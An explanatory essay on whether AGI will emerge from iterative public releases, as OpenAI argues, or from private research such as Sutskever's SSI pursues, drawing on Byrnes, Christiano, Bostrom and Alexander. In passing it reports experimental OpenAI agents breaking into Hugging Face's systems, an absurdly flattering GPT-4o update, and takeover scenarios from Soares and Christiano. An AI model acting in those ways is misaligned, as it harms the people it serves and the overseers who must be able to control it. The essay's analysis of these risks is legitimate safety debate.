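# Whether AGI will come from public products improved step by step or from new research done out of public view

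## Two questions in one dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do, or learn to do, most of the intellectual work that people do. Several companies are trying to build it, but they disagree about how. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, releases a new model every few months and expects these releases to lead to AGI. The first customers got GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 astra model with cyber guardrails*. A successor followed in mid-November, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

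Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) has taken the other course. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two colleagues in June 2024. It set out to build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people across a broad range of intellectual tasks, and to release nothing before then. On its website, SSI describes itself as a "straight-shot" laboratory with one planned product and no product cycles to distract its researchers. In August 2026 one of its investors said a first model was days away, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, but no launch seems to have followed.

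These companies disagree on two questions. The first is whether the decisive work will happen in systems that outsiders can use and examine or somewhere they cannot see. The second is whether the known techniques only need to be scaled up and refined or an idea is still missing. Someone can answer either question without having settled the other.

### How developers make a language model

The systems in dispute are mostly language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Given some text, it calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To generate text, a program picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the function again.

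Pretraining is the first stage. The developer runs the network over an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights so that the tokens which really came next get higher probabilities. The usual score is the average surprise per token, which researchers call the loss:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(token i | all earlier tokens)

Perplexity, which is e raised to the power L, is easier to interpret. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that AI companies adopt perplexity as a common measure of how capable their models are, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*.

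Scaling means using the same method with more data, more parameters and more computation. In pretraining, the loss then falls roughly along a power law, so each tenfold increase in computation removes about the same proportion of the loss that training can still remove. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever called scaling a very low-risk way for a company to invest, because it knows beforehand that it will get something for its money. A company that funds research into new ideas has no such assurance.

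Reinforcement learning usually comes after pretraining. The developer gives the model a problem, the model works through perhaps thousands of steps, and a grader scores the result. Training then makes the steps of successful attempts more likely. Sutskever explained that in the simplest form of this method, the model learns nothing until it has produced a complete solution. Developers also have to decide what the model should practise, a choice they could largely avoid in pretraining by using all the text they could find. According to Sutskever, the companies now have teams that do little besides write new practice tasks.

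A model's weights normally stop changing when training ends. According to Globes, a document that a user supplies sits in a temporary window of text and is gone when the conversation ends. Continual learning would remove this limit by letting the system keep changing through use after its release.

### What would count as AGI

AGI has no agreed definition, and the choice of definition partly decides the dispute. OpenAI has defined it as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that people may look back on the model as the moment AGI arrived. Days earlier, Sam Altman, the chief executive, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term".

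Sutskever has a different target in mind. He told Patel that the term "AGI" caught on as a reaction to "narrow AI", the chess programs that could beat a world champion but do nothing else, and that it went too far. By the standard it suggests, he said, a human being is not an AGI either, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on learning as they go. He imagines something like a brilliant fifteen-year-old who knows rather little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Patel restated this as the difference between a mind that can do every job and one that can learn to do every job, and Sutskever agreed.

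If AGI is a system that already does people's jobs, a developer can work towards it one trade at a time, by finding where the current model fails at accountancy, writing practice tasks, training on them, releasing the new model, and moving on to the next trade. Each release is visibly closer to the goal. If AGI is a system that can learn any job, the same work may bring it no closer, because adding another trained skill does not show that the system has become better at acquiring skills. A model whose weights are fixed after training looks like a doubtful candidate under this definition, however many jobs it does, though one could reply that picking things up within a long conversation is already a kind of learning.

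Under this definition, release would also be part of development, because Sutskever's learner would go through a period of trial and error in each job. So even a laboratory that built such a system in private would have to release it to finish its education.

### Three ways of being out of public view

People who say that AGI will come from work "out of public view" can mean any of three things.

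They may mean published research with no product attached. "Attention Is All You Need," a 2017 paper by researchers at Google, is an example. It introduced the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, and any specialist could read how the method worked.

Whether a company publishes its research is a separate question, since it can sell a product widely and still keep its methods secret. OpenAI sells access to its models but keeps much of how it makes them to itself. When it released figures on its progress in perplexity in November 2026, it noted how competitively sensitive they were. SSI has no products or papers, and *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that it made no research results public in its first two years. When Patel asked Sutskever how a machine might learn as people do, he replied that he had many opinions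 on the subject but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely". He also thinks that rivals who saw a system built on a new principle would not know how it worked, but would know that something different was possible and start looking for it.

A count by The Economist shows how far having no product and publishing nothing can come apart. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, reports that it covered 29 "neolabs", research companies founded over two years, mostly by people leaving the large AI developers. Fewer than 35 per cent had released a commercial product, which is ten at most, while slightly more than half, so at least fifteen, had published code. At least five of them must therefore have published code while selling nothing. (Much of that code was for research demonstrations, and a demonstration can leave out the part that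 matters.)

Finally, internal deployment is a developer's use of a system in its own work, for instance to write software or run experiments. Any company can do this, including one that releases a great deal. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra before its customers did. Hindustan Times reported that in August 2026, weeks before the release, OpenAI paused some internal work on the model to add safeguards.

Some systems fall between public release and purely internal use. OpenAI first released Astra to business users it had approved. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company may in future restrict some systems to trusted users, or release technologies that an AI has developed without releasing the AI itself. In that last case, the public might get a new drug or chip design but never use the system that produced it.

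### Whether an idea is missing

Here, incremental progress means progress that comes from enlarging, tuning or combining known methods. A conceptually new advance relies on a principle of learning or design that those methods lack and that enlarging them would not produce.

OpenAI used to expect AGI to arrive suddenly, with systems that solved toy problems giving way to systems that changed the world. It now regards the first AGI as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) ranks iterative deployment, which means releasing these systems one after another and learning from each, among the most important things OpenAI has figured out. Sutskever told Patel that present methods will "go some distance and then peter out". He thinks a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but not transform everything, because the models generalise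 far worse than people do and nobody yet knows how to fix that.

Some advances are hard to place on either side. Chain-of-thought models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, could be called a combination of existing methods, since they draw on language modelling and reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls the approach a new paradigm, but it released the models to the public in the ordinary way and began learning from their use. A company can evidently believe that progress is gradual and still depend on new ideas to sustain it.

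Putting the two questions together gives four positions.

| | Known methods are enough | A new idea is needed |
|---|---|---|
| **In public view** | AGI will be one point in a series of released systems, each somewhat better than the one before (Sam Altman's OpenAI). | Language models lack something essential, and researchers who publish their work openly are the likeliest to find it (Yann LeCun). |
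| **Out of public view** | AI systems will speed up AI research inside the companies, so that the largest gains come before any release (a prospect that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta both warn about). | A small group, shielded from the market, will find a better way for machines to learn and build on it privately (Ilya Sutskever). |

In this table, "in public view" refers to products for Altman and to papers and open code for LeCun, a Turing Award winner who led AI research at Meta for years. LeCun and Sutskever have similar views on what is wrong with current systems. Sutskever repeats an observation he attributes to LeCun, that a young person learns to drive after about ten hours of practice. They disagree about secrecy.

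The private and incremental position has fewer declared advocates than the others, and most people who describe it are alarmed by it. Pachocki expects that AI could drive advances in training methods as early as 2027, and he wants developers to agree on limits they will not cross until they can monitor their models better. According to Asianet Newsable, Wang expects models to eventually automate research into their own development, and doubts that people could control the process if it ran unconstrained. Both men work for companies that release products, so one company can pursue two of these routes at once. If automated researchers discovered a new principle of learning, a process that began with known methods would have led to a conceptual advance.

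Altman and Sutskever do not fit their places in the table perfectly either. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security. At the end of November, it called for companies to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI still expects a series of systems, but no longer treats the next one as automatic. Sutskever answered "Maybe" when Patel asked whether SSI still planned a straight shot.

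### Three claims for public deployment

OpenAI makes three claims in favor of releasing systems as it develops them, about capability, safety and society. Only the claim about capability bears directly on how AGI will come about. The other two are reasons why AGI should be developed in public, and both could be true even if a secretive laboratory built it first.

The claim about capability is that public use makes systems better. Customers find failures that the developer's own tests missed, and their payments buy computers. The benefit is indirect with today's models because use does not change their weights. Someone has to collect the lessons and train the model again. Continual learning would make the claim much stronger. Patel pointed out that copies of one model could each learn a different job and pool what they had learned, which human workers cannot do, and that the result might be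 a superintelligence even if the software never redesigned itself. A developer without users would not have this pooled learning.

On safety, OpenAI argues that if progress is continuous, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. Patel offered Sutskever a similar argument from engineering. Aircraft crash less often than they did decades ago, and bugs in the Linux operating system are harder to find, mostly because people used these things, noticed the failures and corrected them. Both arguments depend on the next system resembling the last. The governance researcher Robert Trager told Fortune (2025) that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them minor, and that some of OpenAI's future systems may differ a good deal from their predecessors. The commentator thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, goes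 further, arguing that AI has already passed through several discontinuous changes and that more will come. OpenAI concedes part of this when it says that lessons from earlier models or different training methods are useful but not definitive for later ones. So anyone who expects a conceptually new advance has a reason to discount the safety argument, at least for the release that introduces it.

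The claim about society is that people need time to contend with each new level of capability, understand it and integrate it before working out what to do next, as Altman writes. The objection about sudden jumps has less force here, because people may be better prepared for a surprising system if they have lived with the one before it. Sutskever is an unexpected supporter of this claim. He told Patel that reading an essay about powerful AI does not compare with seeing one at work, and that most people in the field cannot picture what is coming either. He also said that over the previous year he had come to put more weight on deploying AI incrementally and in advance. Even a straight shot, as he imagines it, would involve a gradual release, but he leaves open how capable the first released system should be.

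## The argument for releasing AI systems step by step

### From GPT-2 to the pauses of 2026

The first model OpenAI released in stages was GPT-2, an early language model with 1.5 billion parameters. When OpenAI announced it in February 2019, the public could download only a version with 124 million. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full model came out in November. OpenAI held the larger versions back because it feared people would use them to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*.

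OpenAI later attributed this caution to its old belief that AGI would arrive suddenly. In March 2025, it wrote that if this were true, a developer could only practice for it by treating current systems as more dangerous than they looked. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputed this account. The Decoder reported his argument that the gradual release of GPT-2 was already iterative in spirit, and that many safety experts had welcomed it given what people knew at the time.

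The release dates support Brundage's view. OpenAI released four versions of GPT-2 in nine months, each larger than the last, which looks a lot like iterative deployment, the policy that supposedly replaced the approach taken with GPT-2. In April 2026 Altman partly agreed with him, writing that the worry about GPT-2 was misplaced but had led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment. The disagreement matters for later release decisions. The lesson is to release sooner if GPT-2 was a case of excessive caution, but if it was the first case of iterative deployment, then holding a model back until more evidence comes in was part of the policy from the start.

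OpenAI made its fullest argument for step-by-step release in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT came out. It said it wanted to minimize situations in which the world has "one shot to get it right", and that deploying weaker versions of the technology was the way to learn. It also said it would significantly change its plans if releases began to do more harm than good, for instance by empowering malicious actors or accelerating an unsafe race. In OpenAI's *Ten years*, published in December 2025, Altman called iterative deployment "one of our best decisions ever" and said that it had become the industry standard.

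OpenAI's policy looked different by the end of 2026. In April, Altman presented iterative deployment as part of a wider resilience effort, in which companies, governments and society prepare together for what new models can do, and said it was not OpenAI's only safety strategy. Euronews (2026) took the new principles to mean that OpenAI now cared less about AGI and more about a broad rollout. On 18 November, at a New York Times conference, Altman still defended iterative deployment as the only known way to make AI safe, according to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026). But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from the same day, describes a slower process. A model needs a safety review before employees can use it for practical work and another before outsiders can use it. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

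OpenAI's most recent statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, dates from 30 November and does not mention iterative deployment. It proposes limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system, one that wants what they want, if it were far beyond their understanding. At the first of its proposed capability thresholds, developers would have to show that they can monitor their models. Altman had defended iterative deployment less than two weeks earlier, so the omission is little reason to think OpenAI has dropped it. But the emphasis has moved from what a developer learns after a release to what it must demonstrate before going further.

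### The four premises

The case that OpenAI has built up in these documents rests on four premises:

- **AGI is one point in a continuous series of systems.** This is a forecast about capability.
- **Lessons from one system carry over to the next.** This is a claim about safety.
- **Society adapts to AI by using it.** This is a claim about adaptation.
- **Early release keeps later jumps small.** This is a claim about how capability will grow, although OpenAI's reason for wanting small jumps is safety.

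None of these implies that releasing products will produce AGI, but OpenAI does make that claim elsewhere. It wrote in 2023 that wide access would lead to better research and bring in ideas from more people, and Altman wrote in *Ten years* that OpenAI's work would not have reached its present level without users and customers.

### Whether the series is continuous

When OpenAI set out this premise in 2023, it made an exception for an AGI able to accelerate its own progress, which might cause major changes surprisingly quickly. Even if the transition started slowly, OpenAI expected the final stages to go fast, and the stakes would probably be highest then.

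Altman invited Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, to read a draft of the document. Soares replied that he expected sharp changes whatever OpenAI's release policy was, and that continuous deployment would do little to smooth them out. Altman published the document without changing its sentence about preferring a gradual transition to a sudden one.

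Nothing since then has settled the matter. OpenAI can point to a long series of models, each more useful than the one before. But Soares always expected the sharp change to come later, so fairly steady progress so far fits both forecasts. OpenAI has more or less conceded this. It compared the release of ChatGPT to a Rorschach test, because people who expected sudden progress thought the release was bad for safety, while those who expected gradual progress thought it was a chance to learn.

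There is also a difficulty that doesn't depend on any sudden jump. A series can be continuous and still have big steps in it. The size of a step is roughly

step between releases = rate of progress × time between releases

so if progress becomes twice as fast, a company has to release twice as often to keep the steps the same size, or else slow its research down. Altman said in December 2026 that progress had accelerated sharply that year and that he expected it to accelerate again in 2027, by the end of which people's expectations of AI would have "totally changed", according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). He meant this as good news. For a policy that relies on each step being modest, it's at best mixed.

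### Whether lessons carry over

At the November conference Altman argued that some risks appear only once a product is released. Greg Brockman recalled a debate from when OpenAI was launching its first API, which lets other companies' software use its models. One option was to keep systems out of real-world use until they were completely finished. Brockman thought that was the most frightening option, Infobae reported, and did not want to be the person who switched on such a system without having tried more controlled versions first.

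OpenAI tends to conflate working with capable models and releasing them. In 2023 it wrote that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. That is a reason to build such models, but a laboratory with no customers could build them just as well. Release lets a very large number of people use the system in ways its developers would not have thought of, some of them maliciously. That can be valuable, as in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users found it absurdly flattering.

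Soares objects that step-by-step release would not reveal the failure he worries about most. If a system becomes able to overpower the people who run it, it has to be safe the first time it could do so, because nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. A weaker system can't make that attempt, so a developer who watches millions of people use it learns little about what a stronger one would do with the opportunity. Soares told Altman that deploying weak systems would therefore not remove the "one shot" problem, and suspected that the policy was a rationalization for carrying on with enjoyable work. He thought researchers could learn a great deal by other means, such as working out what happens inside existing models, which he said would keep them busy for many years if capabilities stopped advancing.

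OpenAI doubts that anyone can foresee the problems of aligning AI from theory alone, and it looks for safety methods that become more effective as models improve. For example, it says that critiques written by AI have helped people notice flaws in a model's output. If each generation of models helps to check the next, lessons from earlier models carry over, even to systems that people could not check unaided. But OpenAI says it has not yet proved that this will work for superintelligence. Developers could also do this checking before releasing a model, or without ever releasing it.

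Gradual release also offers no protection against a system that does damage while its developer is still testing it. Altman was defending the policy because experimental OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

### Whether society gets time to adapt

OpenAI argues that a gradual transition lets people get used to AI and gives governments time to regulate it while the stakes are still relatively low. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) accepted most of this but argued that it did not support what OpenAI was doing. In his view, a company that wanted society to adapt would release one system, wait until society had adapted and safety researchers had learned all they could from it, and then release another. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late November 2022 and helped Microsoft launch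 its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and it was planning to announce GPT-4 within months. Alexander wrote that nobody thought society had even partly adapted to any of them.

Alexander also worried that moving fast would leave less time for safety research. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date of superintelligence had moved from 2043 to 2031, which would cut that time from twenty years to eight. He thought the forecasters had probably overreacted, but his point doesn't depend on the exact figures. Excitement about a harmless chatbot can still do harm if it brings a dangerous system closer.

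Alexander then guessed at the reasoning OpenAI had left out. A careful company that is two years ahead of a careless one can use that lead at any time by slowing down. Slowing down now would give safety researchers two more years to study chatbots, but they should learn more if the company waits until just before dangerous systems arrive, because they could then spend those years studying something close to those systems. So the company should hurry now and slow down later. Hurrying might also mean that the first frightening accident happens years before the really dangerous systems appear, when governments still have time to react.

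Alexander didn't believe it. He argued that leads in AI had tended to vanish within months as competitors caught up, so a company couldn't count on having one to use. The safety researchers he had talked to were already busy with existing models. And the plan works only if companies that have been racing for years turn cautious at the right moment, when they would lose the most by being cautious.

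His objection seems right as far as it goes. The premise about adaptation supports releasing systems in sequence, but only if the gaps between releases give people time to adapt somewhat. The pace has not obviously slowed. OpenAI lists five product releases between 22 September and 4 November 2026. Some of these made existing abilities cheaper rather than adding new ones. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, came close to the abilities of Astra, the flagship, at a fifth of the price. But people have to adapt to cheap AI too, since a lower price can bring a system to many users who had never tried it.

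OpenAI has moved in Alexander's direction on the most capable models. Altman said in November that it would be "very bad" if the world and the AI companies treated the next four years like the last four (TheWrap, *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*). But he does not advocate waiting for society to catch up. In October he resisted a call for slower development from Anthropic, a rival developer, arguing that the benefits of AI justify accepting some scams, hacks and other misuse (Revell, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*). He said the world should not accept catastrophic risks, however (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*). His position therefore depends heavily on whether anyone can distinguish catastrophic risks from acceptable ones before a release.

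### Whether early release keeps later jumps small

This premise could mean two things. It might mean that the public sees smaller jumps, which is true almost by definition. If a laboratory builds five models and releases only the fifth, people outside see one large jump, and releasing the other four as they are finished would break it up. The premise might also mean that the jumps in capability themselves become smaller. Release alone would not achieve that, because the same five models exist either way.

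In 2023 OpenAI believed the stronger claim because it thought an early start would leave less of a "compute overhang", a surplus of computing power that nobody has yet put to use in AI. In Alexander's reconstruction of the argument, safety researchers would like as much time as possible between an AI that is somewhat smarter than people (he gives it an IQ of 200) and one that is vastly smarter (an IQ of 1,000). If people have already found the efficient methods by the time the first AI exists, further progress requires larger computers, which take time and money to build and are hard to hide. If they have not, the first AI might find those methods itself and use them to get from 200 to 1,000 on existing machines, possibly before anyone notices. So researchers should find the efficient methods now.

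The argument works best if the world's stock of computers grows regardless of what AI companies do, but by 2026 their actions were plainly affecting its growth. In November 2025, Patel put investment in AI at 1 per cent of GDP. The following April, Altman admitted that OpenAI was buying huge amounts of computing power while its revenue was relatively small, and that it was pushing to build data centers around the world. He defended this as a way to make AI cheap enough for everyone. The early start helped to create demand for AI, which is funding computers that would not otherwise exist.

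OpenAI could fairly reply that these machines are busy, so there is no surplus, but a company can reassign busy machines. Sutskever told Patel that large companies use much of their computing power for inference, which means running finished models for customers. If one of those companies found a far more efficient way for machines to learn, it could move some of its computers from inference to the new system. Sutskever also said that researchers may already have enough computers to prove a new idea, even if building the best possible system takes many more.

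Whether the spending makes jumps smaller therefore depends on whether AGI requires a new idea. If it needs only larger versions of known methods, companies that already use nearly all the available computers will have to build more before each advance, which limits the size of each jump. If an idea is missing, as Sutskever believes, whoever finds it will have far more hardware to run it on than they would have had in 2023, so the early spending could make the jump larger.

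The same reasoning also counts against pausing. When OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026, any data centers still under construction kept adding to the computing power available for the next training run. The time gained by pausing may matter more than avoiding a larger jump in capability, but someone who accepted the 2023 argument in full would have to count this buildup as a disadvantage.

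### Sutskever's partial change of mind

Sutskever's original plan for SSI rejected step-by-step release, and he can still make the case for that plan. A company that stays out of the market can avoid what he called the rat race, with its difficult trade-offs, and concentrate on research until it is ready to emerge. But in November 2025 he told Patel that SSI might change course, because superintelligence might take a long time to build and because it would be valuable to have the best and most powerful AI out in the world, having an effect on it.

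The second reason reflects his new emphasis on letting people see AI at work. He compared imagining a future system to talking about being old and frail. A young person can discuss frailty and try to imagine it, but then returns to a life without it. He said only that his change of mind might affect the plans of his company, SSI.

He had come to accept the premise about adaptation, but he did not say that releases would supply the missing idea. His change of mind therefore gives a laboratory a reason to show its discovery to the public, but no reason to expect the public to help find it. Even his straight shot would end in a gradual release, but this is a much weaker commitment than it sounds, because a laboratory could build a superintelligence in secret and then let people use it a little at a time. The largest advance would then have taken place before anyone outside knew about it.

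GPT-2 was a small example of gradual release. OpenAI had the full model from the beginning and released larger and larger versions over nine months. It has generally released each of its later models before the next was ready. Both approaches are gradual, but only the second lets a developer use what it learns from the public to change the system it builds next.

### Bostrom's alternative: hurry, then pause

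In many of the cases the philosopher Nick Bostrom models in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the best course is what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

He considers only the interests of people who are alive now, and starts from the fact that they are all going to die. Suppose that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence arrived and went well, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that it kills everyone at once. Launching it immediately increases life expectancy if

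(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 per cent. The result leans heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same calculation would put the limit at 33 per cent.

This compares launching now with never launching, and the more useful question is how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let m₀ be a person's yearly chance of dying before superintelligence, m₁ the yearly chance after a successful launch, and P the current probability of catastrophe. Bostrom's assumptions then imply that it is worth waiting for as long as

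yearly fall in P > m₀(1 − P) − m₁

If life expectancy is 40 years before the launch and 1,400 years after it, the annual risk of death is 2.5 per cent before (m₀) and about 0.07 per cent after (m₁). With a 20 per cent probability of catastrophe, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it lowers that probability by more than about 1.9 percentage points.

Both very fast and very slow safety progress favor an early launch. When progress is very slow, another year of waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the delay. When it is very fast, most of the risk soon disappears, so there is little reason to keep waiting. The longest delays are justified when progress is between these extremes, and they usually amount to less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety progress is sluggish. Valuing the near future more than the distant future lengthens the delays, at least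 if life after superintelligence is no better than life now. Expecting life to be much better afterwards shortens them.

Bostrom's preferred order of events resembles the reasoning Alexander attributed to OpenAI, in which a developer saves its caution for the end. It fits less well with the idea that the public should live with each system before the next one arrives, because most people could not use the world's most capable AI during the pause. A company could still combine the two by releasing weaker systems along the way and pausing before releasing the decisive one. OpenAI did something like this on a small scale when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

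The model treats the launch as a single event. Bostrom acknowledges that it may be a long series of advances and deployments, though he expects the main considerations to still apply. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. His conclusion depends on leaving out future generations. In a 2003 paper, he found that if their lives count as well, even a very long delay can be worth it, provided it makes human extinction less likely.

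## The argument that a small private group could find the decisive idea

Sutskever's original plan depended on a small laboratory making the largest advance by itself, but he has said little in public about why that should be possible. The fullest argument comes from Steven Byrnes, who dreads the result. His *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) defends an old scenario in which a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, a sudden rise nicknamed "foom". The system would need so little computing power that people used to picture it as a "brain in a box in a basement".

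Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the scenario well known. In the usual version, the system redesigns itself repeatedly. Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks AI capabilities could rise suddenly even without this, if people find the right way for a machine to learn.

### Byrnes's four premises

Byrnes starts his argument with the human brain. Early humans had no texts to imitate, yet their descendants invented writing, science and industry with brains of much the same design. So a learning method that can do this exists, and it needs far less data than current models do. A 13-year-old has typically heard fewer than 100 million words, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens.

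Evolution could have given people a very good way to learn, but it can't have done most of the training in advance by passing on detailed knowledge. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four, so it holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, while the weights of a large language model fill hundreds of gigabytes. Evolution certainly passed on no knowledge of algebra or driving. The first premise is therefore hard to deny, but it leaves open whether people can find the method and whether it would run well on computer chips.

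The second premise is that language models are not a step toward this method, because they get most of their ability by imitating what people have written. The case for a small team depends on this premise because, if language models can reach superintelligence by themselves, the companies with the most computers will probably get there first. Those companies would also have the advantage if language models became good enough at research to find the better method.

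Byrnes holds that a small team could make the discovery. Thousands of well-paid researchers are looking for better methods, but most of them work on language models, which may be why they haven't found this one. A small team might do better by looking elsewhere. It would also need fewer computers to test an idea than a company needs to serve millions of customers.

The last premise is the boldest. Once the new method does anything impressive, Byrnes expects it to need very little more work or computation to become superintelligent. He guesses at somewhere between zero and thirty person-years of research. A rough calculation shows why the claim about computation isn't absurd. Joseph Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, judged that 10¹⁵ operations per second would probably be enough to match the human brain. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so thirty years of human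 learning would take

10¹⁵ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations

Carlsmith estimates that 10¹⁵ operations per second is probably enough to match the human brain, which comes to about 10²⁴ operations over thirty years of learning. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which came out in 2023, took about twenty times as many. A single Nvidia H100 chip can perform close to 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a thousand of them could in theory do thirty years of learning in eleven days. Carlsmith's estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, and the first working version would probably waste a lot of computation. This calculation also leaves out failed experiments.

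Byrnes expects so little further research because a system that has to work everything out for itself can't become useful early through imitation, as language models did. A language model that only half understands accounting can still reproduce much of what accountants write. The other kind of system may look useless until its learning works well, and by then most of the hard research is over. He thinks such a system would probably reach superintelligence before anyone deployed it.

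If he is right, the team might not need to keep its work secret. It could publish early versions that play simple games, and few people would pay attention.

### Why Christiano expects a worse version first

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought AGI was significantly more likely to come as a continuous acceleration spread across a large firm or the whole economy than as a breakthrough within a small group.

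He starts by observing that a slightly worse version of almost anything is easier to build than the thing itself. The worse version may be slower, less reliable or more expensive to run. If many people are trying to build the thing, and the worse version is nearly as valuable, somebody will build the worse version first. An AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would already transform the world, so whoever finally built the incredibly intelligent one would face many nearly equal competitors.

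Under Christiano's proposed test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with the normal rate of about 3 per cent. His "slow" takeoff would therefore be the fastest economic growth in history, and AI would change the world sooner than in Yudkowsky's scenario, where little happens until the very end.

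People who expect a sudden jump often point out that human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet only humans built a civilization. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so easy improvements in those abilities could go unused for a long time. AI developers are always looking for useful abilities, so they should find the easy improvements early.

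In 2021 Yudkowsky went through the essay almost line by line, and he later offered a counterexample in a discussion with Christiano. EfficientZero, a program from researchers at Tsinghua University and Berkeley, had reportedly learned to play Atari games about as well as people, using only two hours of play per game. Yudkowsky thought that, if true, this was "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view of modern AI, because it was an apparent leap in an area where DeepMind had made a substantial effort. But EfficientZero was MuZero, a weaker program that DeepMind had already published, with three modifications. The case is therefore better evidence that a small academic group can overtake a large company than that it can do so without a public predecessor to build on.

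Byrnes can accept that worse versions will come first and still reject Christiano's conclusion. He claims that the worse versions will be so little use that nobody will build an industry on them.

### A method that does nothing until it is complete

Christiano's argument fails when a method is worthless until its last component is in place. In his essay, he called nuclear weapons probably the best counterexample to his view. Suppose that each neutron in a pile of uranium produces, on average, k neutrons in the next generation. If k is less than 1, a single neutron leads to a total of

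1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

neutrons. That makes 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. Once k reaches 1, the sum has no limit. A pile with k at 0.99 is only slightly worse than one that sustains a chain reaction, but as a source of power it is worth nothing.

Enrico Fermi's team built the first pile to cross this threshold in Chicago in December 1942. The public knew nothing about it, and no customer would have paid for the unfinished pile. Fermi measured the neutrons as his team added each layer of graphite and uranium, so he could predict roughly which layer would be enough. He therefore saw a steady approach to the threshold, while the advance was abrupt for everyone outside the project.

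A new learning method could behave like this if its parts were useless on their own. An AI that improves itself could too, if k stands for the number of equally large further improvements that each improvement makes possible. In either case, a laboratory could measure its progress towards the threshold without having anything to sell. But partial success at learning has usually been worth money. Current models learn much less efficiently than people do, and customers still pay for them.

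### Christiano's warning in 2026

Christiano now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he speaks for himself. In November 2026 he gave three public lectures in Toronto. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reproduces his opening claim that there is a high risk of AI systems taking control from people within three years. In an interview a few days later, he told Patel that he saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026).

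He remains unpersuaded by the basement scenario and worries instead about a large AI company whose models take over more and more of its research. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argued that AI had produced more advances in mathematics during October than the previous decade had, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He granted that machine learning is messier and runs into shortages of computing power, but it also attracts far more investment. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that within two months he raised his estimate of the chance of a sustained acceleration from 50 per cent to about two-thirds, while warning that the data were weak.

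thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him saying that his most obvious error as a forecaster was that things have moved "way faster" than he expected. This sits awkwardly with his 2018 test. The world economy has not doubled in four years, or come close. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and then doubled output within a year, the takeoff would be fast by his own definition, even though each model had closely resembled the one before. His argument that worse versions come first would have held up, while his expectation that they would transform the economy first would have failed. Companies may simply not have had time to put the worse versions to use.

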